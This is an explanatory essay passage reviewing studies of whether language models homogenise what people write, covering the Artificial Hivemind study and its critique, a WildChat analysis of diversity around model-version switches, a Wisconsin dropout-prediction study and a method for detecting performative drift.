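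*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times, and software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

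For comparison, randomly paired answers had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is far too low. Random pairs usually answer different requests, so even two very original writers given the same request would score higher. In responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared, Schaeffer and Miranda's team found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers that used different ideas for the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

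The models still repeat themselves under this stricter comparison, but much less than the first comparison suggested. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the critics identified ideas. In the original study, 61% of all pairs from the same request exceeded that threshold, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety.

The original paper's best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. It reported two main groups of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had another language model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, so the answers were even more concentrated on a single idea than the paper had reported. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the original claim, because its answers were among the least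 varied of the twelve topics that the critics tried.

Neither group has measured how varied people's own answers to these requests would be. People have long compared time to a river, and if nine in ten would do so here, the models only reproduce the existing variety. In Taori and Hashimoto's terms, the models would then be calibrated, and retraining would not reduce that variety. If only half of people would mention a river, each round of training on the models' answers would narrow the range. The critics tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. It may soon be hard to measure what people would write without AI, at least through paid online surveys.

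The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of the criticism by describing the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. It also treats better training as one remedy among several. When the critics reworded the request, asking the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés or to avoid the obvious metaphor, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the critics didn't test whether the answers were any good.

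All of this concerns metaphors, mottos and advertising copy. A study of similarity in style can't show whether models that write similar slogans also agree about road charges.

### A year of conversations

Qiu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to observe the whole loop in the second half of the paper that presents their lock-in theorem. They used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and a site that gave access to OpenAI's models. It covers about a year, during which the site switched to newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several times. They reasoned that if newer versions learn from people whom earlier versions have influenced, each switch should speed up the loss of variety in what users write.

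To measure variety, they had a language model extract the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation", about 5.4 million in all. Software then arranged the concepts in a tree, grouping specific concepts under broader ones. The main analysis kept only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. It also excluded 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, because most of these came from programs using the site as a free service.

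Their measure, *lineage diversity*, is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. One finds the smallest branch that contains both and divides the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch. Two varieties of Protestantism might share a small branch, which gives a large ratio, while Protestantism and tax policy might share only the trunk, which gives a ratio of 1. The formula is

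- lineage diversity = 1 − log(average ratio over all pairs) / log(size of the tree)

The result is 1 if all concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. It is 0.5 in a tree of a million concepts where every pair shares a branch of a thousand.

Because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, repeated concepts strongly affect the result. Suppose a tenth of all mentions in this tree are of one concept and the rest are completely unrelated. Then 1% of pairs are identical, each with a ratio of a million, so the average ratio is about 10,000 and diversity falls from 1 to 0.33. Diversity may therefore fall because many people have come to think more alike, or only because a few heavy users keep returning to one subject.

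Over the year, messages sent to GPT-4 on moral, political and religious topics became less varied, while those sent to GPT-3.5 became more varied. Both trends are statistically significant. Across all topics, variety fell for both models. The researchers suggest that users may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, but they don't think this explains the large difference between the models on value-laden topics.

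In their second test, they fitted one curve to diversity before a switch and another to diversity after it, then tested whether the slopes differed at the switch. Most outside influences, such as the gradual arrival of new kinds of users, should change the slope slowly rather than suddenly on that day. The collection has enough data to test three switches, one involving GPT-4 and two involving GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three.

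Other measures mostly agree for the first two of these versions. For the third, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, four of the five other measures gave no significant result, including one that pointed to an increase.

The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check that the change didn't come only from different people using the site. They estimated how a user's variety changed with the number of switches so far, controlling for the date, the user's language, the length of conversations and other factors. All six measures gave a negative estimate, but only two were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.035. The main measure came close to significance at 0.07, while another was at 0.98, which is no evidence of an effect. The agreement among the six measures is also weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because they describe overlapping sets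 of messages from the same users.

### Other explanations for the falls

Several other things could change the slope when the version changes. A new version may be better at some tasks, so people increasingly bring it those tasks as they discover this. It may also write differently, so users who reply to it or quote it mention different concepts. Both effects would begin at the switch even if the developer had trained both versions on the same human data. The test can therefore detect the model's influence on what people write, but it doesn't distinguish a feedback loop from one-way influence.

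There is reason to doubt the loop for GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI's documentation, the training data for all the GPT-3.5 versions in the study ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Only the later stage of training, on ratings and example conversations, could have included data from people whom ChatGPT had influenced, and OpenAI has not published the data it used in that stage.

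Two of the three versions are named after the same date, 25 January 2024, so the site may have adopted them at nearly the same time. A single outside event, such as the start of a university term or a burst of political news, could then have affected both results. The GPT-4 data also have a gap of about four months. WildChat's users chose a free site that made their conversations public, so they may not resemble ChatGPT's users in general.

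Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every other cause and aren't certain why the drops in variety occur. They argue that other companies' new models can't explain the drops, because those releases didn't coincide with the switches. They also report that variety sometimes rose over time, perhaps because people discovered new uses for the models.

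Even if the loop caused the fall in variety, the result would be homogenization, not lock-in. Users who write about fewer subjects haven't necessarily come to agree on them, and the study doesn't test whether contrary evidence could still change their minds. Its main contribution is showing that researchers can look for the loop in ordinary chat records. A switch to a model version with new abilities but no new human data would make a good comparison, because the loop should cause no extra loss of variety there.

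### Predictions that changed little

A system designed to influence people can also have little effect on them. Wisconsin's public schools use software that predicts which pupils are at risk of dropping out, so that staff can help them in time. If the help works, the predictions are self-negating, like those of the hospital model that flags patients likely to return.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues examined nearly ten years of records and found that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk. To estimate the system's effect, they compared pupils whose scores were just above or below the cutoff for a higher-risk label, who should otherwise be similar. The labels may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

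Such weak feedback helps a developer who retrains the model, because the records still show what would have happened without the predictions, but it is disappointing for the pupils, because the predictions did little to change their outcomes. The researchers also argue that schools could target help just as well using only information about pupils' schools and districts, without individual predictions.

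The Wisconsin system differs from a chat assistant partly because its predictions could affect outcomes only if a member of staff saw the label, had the time and money to act on it, and knew of something that works. An assistant's answer directly reaches the person it might influence. Accurate predictions at a large scale therefore don't imply strong feedback, and researchers have to measure its strength for each system.

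### Detecting feedback in a stream of data

Ordinary monitoring software detects shifts in a company's incoming data but doesn't show whether the company's own model caused them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for *performative drift*, the part of a shift that the model's own predictions cause.

The CheckerBoard method temporarily replaces a model's predictions with an artificial pattern. For example, a video platform could divide new videos into bands by length, label alternate bands "will be popular" and "won't be popular", and swap the labels after every 1,000 videos. If creators respond to the favourable label by making more videos of similar length, each band will grow while it has that label and stop growing when it loses it. A holiday or a new fashion would also change the number of videos, but its effect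 is unlikely to alternate in step with the labels. The method compares growth under the two labels and reports drift if the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers tested the detection method on artificial data and on data sets to which they had added feedback. It detected strong feedback reliably, but weak feedback only when each label stayed in place long enough. When there was no feedback, it still reported some in between 0% and 20% of runs, depending on the settings. The researchers consider this promising, but at their 1% significance threshold, one would expect false positives in only a few percent of runs. Detection also became harder when the platform used the artificial pattern for only some cases and its real model for the rest.

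Unlike passive monitoring, the method requires the company to give people predictions it knows to be arbitrary. This may be acceptable for a video ranking but hardly for a medical risk score. A chat company could instead alternate between two equally accurate versions of an answer, for example by changing which side's argument about the city's charge comes first.

Lasting effects are a bigger obstacle with opinions. If part of a shift in opinion lasts for months, people who read the first version will still be influenced by it after the company switches to the second, and the two periods will look alike. The company would have to run each version for months, or give the versions to separate groups and never swap them.

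### What only the companies can measure

A provider can measure things that outsiders can only estimate. It records which version answered each user and when, and it can release a new version to randomly selected users first. Comparing what the two groups write over the following months would show how much the new version influences users and how much of that influence lasts. This would rule out most of the rival explanations for the WildChat result. Qiu and colleagues say AI companies are well placed to run such studies.

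Only the provider knows what went into training, including the share of recent conversations, the weight given to users' ratings and the pages left after filtering. It could also search a web crawl for passages its own model wrote, at least where it still has the conversations. This would estimate q better than any detector, because it would separate its model's text from that of other models.

Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that randomly alters a chatbot's answers, similar to the one Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used to rearrange search results. Without the company's help, outside researchers could use it to measure how the model affects people. They could measure what the next version learns from those people only if the company trained one version with their data and one without, and let researchers compare the two.
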